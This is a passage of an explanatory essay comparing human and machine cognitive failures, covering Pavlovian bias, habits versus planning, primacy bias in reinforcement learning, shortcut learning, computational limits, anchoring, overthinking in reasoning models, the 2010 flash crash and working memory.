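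Practice did not reliably help. The chicks in the cup-only version first learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked the meeting point, where they turned round and ate. As they improved, they began to turn too early, saw the cup and chased it away, and their success rate fell again. In the version where the surroundings moved, one chick found a method. It sidestepped along the alley with its head up, watching a piece of tape above the cup, and looked down only when it stood in front of the tape. It failed on 6 of its last 60 trials, but whenever it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the others.

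Schulz and Dayan treat the chicks' failure as Pavlovian misbehaviour, in which an automatic tendency to approach food keeps the animal from gaining more by doing something else. Hershberger explained it through feedback, arguing that a chick acts to make the food look larger and keeps correcting the difference between what it sees and what it wants to see. In the reversed alley, each correction makes the error larger. A thermostat wired backwards fails for the same reason when it heats a room that is already too hot. If Hershberger is right, any controller that takes the direction of its actions' effects for granted can fail this way, whether it is an animal or a machine. He added that a system able to reorganise itself could in principle correct for the reversal, but his chicks did not do so in a hundred trials.

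People show a milder version of this. In the go/no-go task, a volunteer learns by trial and error whether to act or hold still when each signal appears. Some signals offer a reward for the right choice, and others threaten a punishment for the wrong one. According to *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, people are typically quicker to learn to act for a reward or hold still to avoid punishment than to hold still for a reward or act to avoid punishment. In *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning*, volunteers chose correctly 81.1 per cent of the time when they had to act to win a reward and 65.1 per cent when they had to hold still to win one.

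Unlike most of the chicks, people can largely overcome the bias. The volunteers in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* learned all four pairings, though some did much better than others. Not everyone has the bias. *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population* reports that people acted more often when a reward was immediate than when it was delayed, even when acting was a mistake, but many participants showed no effect or the opposite one.

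Keller and Marian Breland trained some animals to drop an object in return for food. The animals did well at first but later held on to the object instead. One proposed explanation covers these animals as well as the volunteers and the chicks. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* describes it as a conflict between a system that responds to anything associated with a reward and another that learns which actions earn the reward.

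An ordinary reinforcement learner has only the second system. It can connect any action with any reward, so it would learn to walk away from the cup as readily as towards it. Schulz and Dayan regard this flexibility as a benefit of starting out nearly blank. A designer might build in a tendency to approach the charger so that a robot could find it without weeks of practice, but the robot could then fail as the chicks did if reaching the charger required moving away from it.

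### Habits and plans

A learner without reflexes can still be slow to give up actions that used to work. How slow it is depends on whether it acts from habit (model-free choice), using values stored from past reward, or plans (model-based choice), working out the values again each time.

A model-free learner gets 10 units of food from one lever and could get 2 from another. When the first lever stops working, the learner corrects its stored value for that lever by a tenth of the prediction error after each unrewarded trial, so after *n* such trials the value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

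| Unrewarded trials | Stored value of the first lever | Value of the second lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.06 | 2 |
| 16 | 1.85 | 2 |

The habitual learner switches only after sixteen unrewarded trials, by which time it has forgone 32 units. A model-based learner that sees someone empty the food store behind the first lever needs no unrewarded trials. It predicts a yield of 0 from that lever and 2 from the second, so it switches. It has this advantage because it can use what it saw. If the only sign of the change is that food fails to arrive, and food was already erratic, the model-based learner also has to wait for enough failures to be sure.

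A model-free learner could adapt faster with a higher learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, it would switch after three failures. But if the first lever had always paid 20 on half the trials and nothing on the rest, three failures in a row would be common, and the fast learner would often abandon an action worth five times the alternative. The best rate depends on how often the world changes, which the learner also has to estimate. Schulz and Dayan list the expected rate of change among the settings that can be wrong in a person or a machine.

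Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe two systems that control behaviour in rats and people. The goal-directed system tracks contingency, the difference between the chance of an outcome when the animal acts and the chance when it does not. The habit system registers only that the situation and the action occurred together. Psychologists find out which system an animal is using by changing what its action achieves. If food arrives 60 per cent of the time whether or not the animal presses a lever, the contingency is zero and a goal-directed animal has no reason to press, but an animal acting from habit keeps pressing. It also keeps pressing if the experimenter makes the food worthless. Behaviour usually begins as goal-directed and becomes habitual with long practice, and recent stress pushes both rodents and people towards habit.

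Habits survive because planning takes a lot of computation. With three possible actions at each of ten steps, a planner has 59,049 sequences to consider, whereas a stored value is available at once. Schulz and Dayan infer that artificial systems should, like brains, combine the two methods, and can therefore go wrong by relying on one where the other is needed. They also report that researchers have linked several psychiatric disorders to overuse of one method or the other. Their argument for a shared cause is persuasive, since the trade-off depends on arithmetic rather than neurons. But it remains a prediction about machines that use both methods, and the program with the two levers is rigid because it uses only one.

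### Options that a learner stops trying

The learner at the broken lever collects evidence against its habit each time it pulls, unlike the forager that stays away from a patch after it has improved. Occasional visits would correct the forager's mistake, but they yield less while the patch is still poor. Suppose a learner gets 4 units from one source and correctly believes that another yields only 1. Then the second source improves to 10. If the learner tries the second source once in every twenty choices, it will need four visits, or about eighty choices, to raise its estimate above 4. Before the improvement, each visit to the second source yielded 3 units less than the first source would have.

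Two learners with the same abilities, in the same place, can behave differently permanently if one had a worse start and neither explores. Schulz and Dayan call this path dependence and illustrate it with children who wait, or don't wait, for a larger reward. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, gave 28 children aged three to five a reason to trust or distrust a researcher before offering them a marshmallow. The researcher first asked each child to wait for better art supplies and then for better stickers. She came back with both for half the children, and with only an apology each time for the other half. Then she put one marshmallow on the table, promised two if the child could wait, and left for up to fifteen minutes.

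Children whose researcher had kept her promises waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and 9 of the 14 lasted the full time. Those she had let down waited an average of 3 minutes and 2 seconds, and only 1 of the 14 lasted the full time. The two groups did not differ systematically in how much they smiled or fidgeted at the start of the wait, which counts against the idea that the disappointed children were just in a worse mood. Psychologists had long used waiting times in this task to measure self-control. Kidd and colleagues' result indicates that much of the impatience may be sound reasoning from experience, though they do not deny that self-control matters.

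The experiment shows the first half of path dependence, adaptation to an unreliable environment. It does not test the second half, because nobody then moved the disappointed children to a reliable researcher to see whether they stayed impatient. Schulz and Dayan had to imagine that part. A child who expects broken promises eats the marshmallow at once and so never learns whether the researcher would have kept this one. At the end of the experiment, every child got three more marshmallows, whether or not they had waited.

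### What helpless animals learn

Learned helplessness, Schulz and Dayan's other example of an animal held back by its past experience, is less simple than the first. The research began by accident, when two students found that dogs that had received shocks in one apparatus later failed to escape shocks in another, even though they only had to jump over a small hurdle. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier then compared three groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first but could not control them. The third group received no shocks. Only the second group later had trouble learning to escape. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that their actions were useless and expected the same in the new apparatus.

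In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded that passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that animals can learn that they have control. They had originally explained the passivity as learned. But it wore off after two or three days, which is odd for a lesson about how the world works. If the passivity were learned, it would be a clear case of path dependence, because an animal that doesn't try to escape never discovers that it could.

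Baratta and colleagues describe the evidence from rats that turned a wheel to stop the shocks. Shock produces passivity by strongly activating a group of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem. When a rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. When researchers switched off this part of the cortex while rats were turning the wheel, the rats learned to stop the shocks as well as ever but were afterwards as passive as rats that had had no control. Researchers also activated the same area in rats that could not stop the shocks, and those rats later escaped normally.

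The classic experiment is poor evidence for a failing shared with machines. The rat's passivity comes from a particular chemical response to stress and fades as the brain cells recover, and a standard reinforcement learner has no comparable response. (Schulz and Dayan cite the 2016 revision for their example.) Better evidence for path dependence is that young male rats that had once controlled a shock were still protected against the effects of uncontrollable shock 56 days later.

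This protection depends on how the animal learns. Female rats turned the wheel as well as males did but got no protection from it. They were relying more on the habit system, and when researchers shifted them to the goal-directed system, they were protected. A rat can therefore exercise control competently even when the part of its brain that tracks whether its actions affect outcomes does not detect that control.

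Even so, *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* describes people who have learned that outcomes do not depend on what they do, and who may therefore see effort as pointless. A machine could also stop trying for this reason, without any serotonin. To estimate whether outcomes depend on its actions, a learner has to know what happens when it acts, and it no longer gets that information once it stops acting.

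### Early lessons in a network

A network can also have all the evidence it needs and fail to learn from it. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) documents this failure in agents that combine reinforcement learning with a neural network. These agents often store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. This makes good use of scarce data, but the agents train most on their earliest experiences.

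In the most extreme experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They let it collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on those alone, and then returned to normal training. After almost a million more steps of experience, the agent had still not recovered. No developer would train an agent that way, but an agent that made nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, also performed badly.

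The failing agent had collected good enough data to learn from. When Nikishin and colleagues gave that data to a fresh network of the same design, the new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. In another task, an agent that was making no progress had reached the goal in about 2 per cent of its attempts, so its stored data included successes that it could not use. More exploration would not have fixed this failure, which makes it different from that of the forager who never goes back to a patch.

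Nikishin and colleagues took the term "primacy bias" from psychology. People who receive a series of facts often generalise from the first ones and pay less attention to the rest. The researchers conclude that artificial agents have the same bias, but what they measured is a similar outcome. They attributed it to overfitting, in which a network matches its early examples so closely that it cannot adapt to later ones. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more recent work has moved away from that explanation towards measurable faults in the network, such as units that no longer respond, weights that keep growing, and internal features that lose their variety. A person who clings to a first impression need not have any of these faults. Until someone finds a common cause, it is best to treat the resemblance between the human and artificial biases as superficial.

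### Cloudy days and missing tanks

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. In the possibly apocryphal story of the tank detector, the network learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, because its training photographs showed camouflaged tanks only on cloudy days and empty forest only on sunny ones. The sentence software that treated an extra word as a sign of contradiction is a better-documented case.

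Suppose 90 per cent of the pictures with tanks are cloudy and 90 per cent of the pictures without tanks are sunny. A network that looks only at the weather will be right 90 per cent of the time, including on new pictures from the same collection. On pictures where the weather is unrelated to tanks, it will be right half the time. If the army photographs its tanks mainly in sunshine and the empty forest mainly under cloud, the score could fall to 10 per cent.

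The chicks and the network have the same problem at the computational level. Past experience fitted more than one rule, the learner's bias favoured one of them, and the rules first gave different results in the new environment. A human recruit would be less likely to make the network's mistake, because she already knows what a tank is and why the army wants the pictures, while the network received only pictures and labels.

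Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system trained on and the data it receives later. In the tank story, only the mix of pictures changes, and the right answer for each picture stays the same. On the island with the poisonous red berries, the right answers change, so relying on old experience is worse than having none.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to current language models, because the measured failures come from simulated robots and from sentence-processing software described in 2019. Training on a large part of all published text gives a model far more variety than either of those had, which should remove many shortcuts but also makes the remaining ones difficult to detect. Testing a model on something unlike its training data requires knowing what was in that data, and outsiders seldom do. A correct answer may mean that the model generalises well, or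 that its training data contained something very similar.

### Retraining, resetting and wider data

Machines are arguably much easier to correct than people. Nikishin and colleagues used a crude method: at regular intervals, they reset the last layers of the network, or in one case the whole network, and let it relearn from stored experience. A therapist cannot do this for a patient who learned the wrong lesson early in life. On a set of simulated movement tasks, the typical score rose from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another. Performance collapsed briefly after each reset and usually recovered within a few thousand steps.

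But the method works because the agent keeps its experience. When the researchers also emptied the replay buffer, performance dropped sharply. Their tasks also stayed the same throughout. If the environment has changed, a fresh network trained on the old buffer will relearn the outdated behavior.

Wider training data helps when the learner has seen too few kinds of case, as with the tanks. It helps less when the right answers differ from place to place. Pictures of red berries from both islands would give the animal contradictory evidence, unless it could also tell which island it was on. However much data the learner has, it must still make assumptions about cases it has not seen.

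Someone also has to notice the fault. The weather-detecting network passes every test its developers draw from their own collection, so they have no reason to retrain it. Editing the fault out by hand is also unrealistic, because it is spread over possibly millions of weights. Schulz and Dayan therefore recommend changing the experience a machine gets, much as a therapist persuades an anxious patient to go back to a place he avoids.

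Outdated habits matter most in systems that influence their own data. Suppose a bank's program has learned from a few bad years to refuse loans to everyone in a certain district. The district recovers, but the program receives no repayment records from people it has turned down, so retraining it every month on the bank's latest records changes nothing. To find out whether the district has recovered, the bank would have to make some loans that the program would refuse, and accept the losses if the program is right.

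## Processing speed and computational shortcuts

A decision-maker with a sound goal and accurate beliefs can still choose badly if it doesn't have time to work out the best action. Schulz and Dayan expected both people and machines to fail this way. Yet they also put severe limits on processing speed first in their list of human flaws that machines escape. Both claims can be true only if a machine can be far faster than a person and still run short of time.

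### How fast people and machines are

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, cites an estimate that a person can communicate at most 60 bits per second by talking or reading. A bit is the information in the result of one fair coin toss. He puts a computer's rate at about a billion bits (a gigabit) per second, some 17 million times as fast.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of the past century and concluded that people perceive, think and act at an even lower rate, about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, writes two words, or ten letters, a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. In one record attempt at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the solver first studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements,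 so the solver took in about 65 bits, at about 12 bits per second.

The figure depends on what one counts. Zheng and Meister's examples range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second when counting sounds and about 13 when counting words. Ten bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and Lawrence's figure of 60 is not wildly inconsistent with it.

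Slow nerves alone do not explain the slowness. The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10, the same rate as the whole person's behaviour. Zheng and Meister regard the roughly 100-million-fold gap between the senses and behaviour as unexplained. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the 10 bits per second measure how quickly a person can settle on one outcome rather than another, so a faster link between brain and computer would not raise the rate.

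The brain may have at least as much computing power as a computer. Lawrence uses an estimate that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second, 100 million times what a desktop computer could do in 2017. This is a weak estimate of the brain's computing power, because a simulation may take far more arithmetic than the brain itself does. But it suggests that people are limited by their ability to communicate results rather than by their processing power.

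The comparison with a gigabit cable also overstates the machine's advantage, because the cable carries raw data, while the human figure of 10 bits per second includes only choices that matter to a task. If a language model writes 100 words a second, its output, counted the same way as the typist's, is 500 bits per second. That is fifty times the human rate, rather than millions of times. The machine's larger advantage is that its owner can run thousands of copies at once.

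### Three human limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traced much of what is distinctive about human thought to limits on time, computation and communication.

People have little time to learn. A whole life provides less than a million hours of experience, and someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive long enough to see them. People therefore need strong inductive biases. Machines can rely on more data instead. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person talking without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that many words.

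Each person also has one brain of fixed capacity, and Griffiths thinks this is why people divide problems into subgoals. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take around 50 moves and work through stages, such as completing one side first. A computer can use an enormous table to look up the shortest solution, which never takes more than 20 moves. The human method takes more moves, but its instructions fit in a booklet. Experts at the board game Go found the play of some programs alien because they could not identify a subgoal behind a move that the program had chosen for a small advantage many moves later.

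Finally, people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language, teaching and institutions to build on what others have learned. Losing a machine may matter little if it has already sent its data to another machine.

Griffiths expected machines without these limits to lack some human traits, and machines under the same limits to develop them. On this view, it matters whether a machine's computation is limited while it is making a decision. Its owner can usually buy more computers, but a waiting customer, an approaching obstacle or a budget still limits how much it can compute. The table for the Rubik's cube works because the cube never changes and the solver can see all of it, conditions that few decisions meet.

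### Why speed does not solve the problem

Suppose a planner has ten options at every move and checks every possible sequence of moves. Each extra move multiplies the work by ten. The table compares a planner that checks one sequence per second with one that is a million times faster.

| Moves ahead | Sequences | Slow planner | Fast planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
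| 6 | 1 million | 12 days | 1 second |
| 9 | 1 billion | 32 years | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 32,000 years | 12 days |

In the same amount of time, a planner that is a million times faster can look six moves further ahead. Six moves can easily decide a game, so the extra speed is useful. But a planner that needs to look 30 moves ahead cannot do it by this method at either speed.

The number of possible plans grows much faster when the results of moves are uncertain. If each move can have two results, a full plan has to include a response to each of them. A plan for three moves then has one opening choice, two second choices and four third choices. With ten options for each of these seven choices, there are 10 million possible plans. A plan for four moves has fifteen choices, which gives 10¹⁵ possible plans. Going from three moves to four multiplies the number of plans by 100 million,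 so a million-fold speed-up is not enough to search even one move further in the same time.

Working out what to believe is difficult for the same reason. Thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion possible combinations, and each additional fact doubles that number. A million-fold speed-up would let a planner that considers each combination separately handle only about twenty more facts.

Better methods avoid listing every possibility, but mathematicians have found limits to what any method can be expected to do. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning when the state of the world is partly hidden is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference in a network of connected facts is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby later showed that even approximating the answer with a guaranteed accuracy is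 NP-hard. In the worst case, the work required by every known method for these problems grows explosively with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this.

These results concern the worst case, and many real problems are much easier. A doctor with a feverish patient, for example, can ignore nearly all the facts she knows. Shortcuts work by exploiting this kind of structure, and they fail when a problem lacks it. The theorems apply to any computer, whether it is made of neurons or silicon, so they are the strongest support for Schulz and Dayan's claim that machines "suffer from the same formal problems". The theorems don't predict which errors a machine will make, because that depends on the shortcut it takes.

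### Stopping before the answer is right

A decision-maker that cannot find the best action can still try to make the best use of the computation it has. Resource-rational analysis explains human errors on this basis. Researchers work out what a person should do given the time and effort that thinking takes, then compare that with what people do. Griffiths uses the related term "rational meta-reasoning" for the problem of deciding how to think.

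One example is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to their starting point. Someone guessing the boiling point of water at the top of Mount Everest may start from 100°C, know this is too high and adjust downwards, but stop before reaching the true value of about 70°C.

Suppose a first guess is 40 units too high, and each step of thought leaves 90 per cent of the remaining error. Each step also costs 0.5, in the same units as the error. After *n* steps, the total cost is:

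total cost = 40 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5*n*

The first step removes 4 units of error, far more than the 0.5 needed to justify the time it takes. The twentieth removes 0.54, which is barely enough, and the twenty-first would remove only 0.49. The thinker should therefore stop after 20 steps, when the estimate is still about 4.9 units too high. Someone who began 40 units too low would stop about 4.9 units too low. Their estimates would differ by nearly 10 units because of where they started, although both had used their time perfectly.

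A faster thinker spends less time on each step. The table shows what happens if each step takes a hundredth of the time, and then if the problem is also harder, so that each step leaves 99.9 per cent of the error.

| Cost of a step | Error left after each step | Steps taken | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 20 | 4.9 |
| 0.005 | 90% | 64 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 99.9% | 2,079 | 5.0 |

The final error is roughly proportional to the time a step takes divided by the fraction of the error that the step removes. Faster processing shortens each step, while a harder problem reduces the fraction removed. A machine working on human problems at machine speed should therefore show almost no anchoring of this kind, but the bias returns if people give it proportionally harder problems. They have good reason to do so, since they need a machine less for problems they can solve themselves.

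Falk Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested the human side of this account in experiments published in 2018. They let people take as long as they liked over numerical estimates and varied the penalties for delay and for error. People adjusted further from their starting values when the penalty for error was higher, and less far when the penalty for delay was higher. This held whether people came up with the starting values themselves or the experimenters supplied them. The theory predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if anchoring is just a fixed defect.

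A theory like this can explain away almost any mistake by assuming that thinking took too much time or effort, so it needs independent evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of thinking. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, looked for this evidence in more than 12 million games. Players thought longer in positions where extra computation was more useful, and stronger players did so more consistently. A simple model that used the measured disadvantage of spending time on the clock reproduced the general pattern. People seem to divide their thinking time sensibly, at least in a game they know well.

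A program that adjusts a first guess step by step, under the same trade-off between speed and accuracy, should also stop short of the correct answer, and its anchoring would then share a cause with human anchoring. But a language model could also anchor because it learned the bias from human text, so finding anchoring in a chatbot does not show that it is saving computation.

### Plans that begin with a loss

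A planner can also save effort by dropping some sequences of moves early, which computer scientists call pruning. In a 2012 study, Quentin Huys and colleagues asked volunteers to plan sequences in which each move brought a gain or a loss. The volunteers tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as they reached a large loss.

Suppose one plan loses 70 points and then gains 140, while another gains 20 and then loses 20. The first plan is better by 70 points, but a planner that stops at the loss of 70 never considers the gain that follows. Huys and colleagues found that people kept pruning plans at large losses even when this left them much worse off. They concluded that a large loss triggers pruning as a reflex, much as food triggers approach in a chick. Volunteers with more signs of low mood pruned more, though none had been selected as patients.

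Machines prune too, sometimes without any risk of error. A chess program can discard a line of play once it has proved that the opponent would never allow it, and this cannot change the program's choice of move. At best, the method lets the program look about twice as far ahead in the same time. To look further, the program has to discard lines that only seem unpromising, and it may then miss a strong move. The Go program AlphaGo searched less among moves to which it gave a low probability. In 2016 it lost one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol after he played a move to which it had given a probability of about one in ten thousand, according to its developers at DeepMind.

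People and machines both need to prune, but machines may not share the human reflex against losses. AlphaGo neglected a move because it seemed improbable, whereas the volunteers neglected a plan because part of it was unpleasant. To show the human failing in a machine, an experimenter would have to find that it neglects a plan when the loss comes at the start but considers the plan when the loss comes at the end and the total is the same.

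### Do reasoning models think longer where people do?

Every token of a reasoning model's output takes time and computation. According to *Exstill* (2026), providers sell reasoning as an adjustable setting. OpenAI's setting runs from "none" to "max", and the company charges for the tokens used. These limits contradict *Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025), which describes modern AI as facing virtually no restrictions on time, computing power or energy.

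*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examines how much the way options are presented, such as setting a default, sways a model's decisions. More reasoning made the strongest models harder to sway, but it also raised the cost. When GPT-5 was given a default option, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort about 100 times as much. A company that wants to save money may therefore accept a more easily influenced agent. According to resource-rational analysis, people make the same kind of trade-off.

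If people and models allocate thought according to the same difficulties, they should spend more of it on the same problems. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes how Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested this. They gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, timed the people and counted the models' tokens. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles that required finding the rule behind a change in a coloured grid took the most of both.

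For DeepSeek-R1, one of the models, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 between human times and token counts among problems of the same type, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. The correlation across the averages of the seven types was 0.97, though that figure rests on only seven points.

Critics soon questioned what the match meant. Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's effort setting barely affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote at length even about 2 + 2. They suspected it had simply learned to be wordy. Dujmović objected that similar behaviour does not establish similar mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in how the amount of processing varies, not in the procedure behind it. In Marr's terms, they placed the similarity at the computational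 level, which is also where one would look for a shared cause.

Hu and Wang ran two open models at low, medium and high effort, and the match with human times hardly changed. This was a weak test, because the effort setting also hardly changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic. The models wrote more for harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons, for example when a sum had three numbers instead of two. This result is more telling, because wordiness alone would not produce the pattern so reliably.

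Their article also cites a finding that the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34 when developers trained smaller models to imitate a larger model's written reasoning. The smaller models copied the form of the reasoning, but their effort matched human effort much less closely. This suggests that the match comes mainly from training that rewards correct answers, not from imitating text.

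The match between human response times and model token counts does not extend to every task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found it in problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts, even after controlling for question length, which by itself correlated with human response times at 0.67. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general link. Only one of its models, o4-mini, used more tokens on the items that took people longer. People may hesitate over an invented word because of its sound or spelling, and a model has no obvious reason to share that difficulty.

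Even when people and models put more effort into the same problems, they may use that effort differently within a single problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same grid puzzles. People's successful attempts took about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Some people seem to have given up early, while models kept writing and still got the answer wrong.

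Part of the human difference arises because solving a puzzle requires filling in more squares, and adjusting for this roughly halved it. Wang also had only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models, not between one model's successful and failed attempts. The pattern was similar in a test of intuitive reasoning but less clear in a third task. Still, a correlation with human response times would not show this contrast.

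### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

In the anchoring example, every step of thought reduced the error, and the only reason to stop was that further steps took time. In real reasoning, further steps can also lead away from a correct answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions with distracting material in the middle. A question might state that you have an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant probabilities, and then ask how many fruits you have.

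Claude Opus 4 answered almost all of these questions correctly with little or no reasoning. When Gema and colleagues prompted it to reason at greater length, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent. Its written reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 lost less accuracy, and longer reasoning did not reduce the models' accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests.

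Gema and colleagues also let the models choose how much to write, then sorted five answers to each question by length. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70 per cent of the time in its shortest answers and 30 per cent in its longest. Its accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers controlled the length, so the long answers may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. The same doubt applies to *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which sorted answers in the same way and found that, with distractions, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every test and model.

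In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each step of reasoning and had them answer. Models could often give the right answer after few or no steps, but then kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. Stopping each time at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average, more than the models had gained from their reasoning training.

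Stopping a model this way requires already knowing the answer. The method also counts lucky guesses as right answers. A model that made a new random guess among four options at each of ten points would be right at least once 94 per cent of the time. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main explanation, because models lost right answers more often when they had to write their own answers (24 per cent) than when they chose from a list (11 per cent), where lucky guesses are easier. They mostly tested small open models that work with images, and the size of the effect may be quite different in the strongest systems of 2026.

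Accuracy usually rises with the length of reasoning and later falls, a pattern that *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes as an upside-down U. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts the start of overthinking at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones, so no single limit suits every question. In experiments by Caldarella and colleagues, common methods of stopping early removed up to half of the redundant reasoning but did not prevent models from abandoning right answers.

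People and models both have difficulty judging whether another step of thinking is worthwhile. They can't be sure what the step would achieve without taking it, and estimating its benefit also uses computation, so they need a shortcut for that decision too. But Wang's results suggest that people often stop too soon and models often stop too late.

### Cautious programs in a falling market

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. A joint report by the two American market regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, without regard to price. Other fast programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program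 sold faster.

Researchers have disputed how much that one order mattered, but what followed is less controversial. Many programs that normally stood ready to buy and sell had safeguards that paused them when prices moved abnormally. As these programs stopped trading, sellers found few buyers, and shares in some large companies briefly sold for a cent.

Schulz and Dayan use such withdrawals as an example of caution that backfires. Each pause was sensible by itself, since an owner who cannot tell a real crash from faulty data could lose a lot of money by continuing to trade. The harm came from so many pausing at once. If one of ten dealers who are ready to buy leaves, the other nine can absorb the selling, but if all ten leave at the same threshold, nobody is left to buy, and each takes the falling price as confirmation that leaving was right.

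People have also withdrawn from falling markets. During the crash of October 1987, investors complained that dealers were not answering their telephones. The human and machine failures appear to share a cause, since withdrawing protects the individual trader but removes the buyers everyone else was counting on. Faster trading left people less time to react, and in 2010 the crucial part of the fall was over before most of them could work out what was happening. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices there began to recover after the pause.

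Speed also multiplies ordinary mistakes. A clerk who makes fifty decisions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong makes a mistake about once every twenty days. A program with the same error rate that makes 50 million decisions a day gets 50,000 wrong each day. Different clerks also tend to make different mistakes, so a colleague may catch one, but copies of a program make the same mistake in the same situation, so comparing their answers won't reveal it.

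Because machines are free of Griffiths's third limit, an owner can copy whatever one machine learns to the rest, but can copy faults as easily as skills. Schulz and Dayan give the example of Ripple20, a set of security flaws that researchers found in 2020 in a small piece of widely used networking software. The flaws put hundreds of millions of devices at risk. A repair can spread just as fast, but only to devices that someone can still find and update.

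## Memory: capacity, interference and forgetting

A memory can be too small, return the wrong item, or lose old items when new ones arrive. Machines have a clear advantage over people only in size, although Schulz and Dayan named memory, alongside speed, as a severe limit that machines escape.

### How much people and models can hold

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and use over a few seconds. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that adults can hold about four items in it when they cannot rehearse or group them. An item can be any familiar unit, so "BBC" counts as one item rather than three. Language models can take in far more at once. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared 39 models whose context windows ranged from 8,000 tokens to 2 million, which is enough for more than a dozen novels.

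A context window is in some ways more like a document on a desk than like working memory, since the text stays in front of the model. But people have limits even with the document in front of them. *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* describes working memory as a system for making temporary bindings, for example between a word and its place in a list, and attributes its small capacity to interference between the bindings. People who score higher on standard working memory tests also tend to do better on tasks that require new bindings but keep all the information visible, so that nothing has to be remembered.

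*Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory* describes how the psychologist Klaus Oberauer separated memory for words from memory for their positions. He showed people lists of two to eight words, pointed to a position and asked which word had been there. As the lists got longer, people chose only a few more words from outside the list, but they lost track of which word had been where. Oberauer concluded that the limit lies in the bindings between words and positions. If he is right, a larger store alone would not remove the limit. Language models are a good place to test this because their store is enormous.

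### Finding the latest value

Someone who has changed a password may keep typing the old one. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which old material disrupts recall of new material. In retroactive interference, new material disrupts recall of old material, as when the same person forgets the old password after learning the new one.

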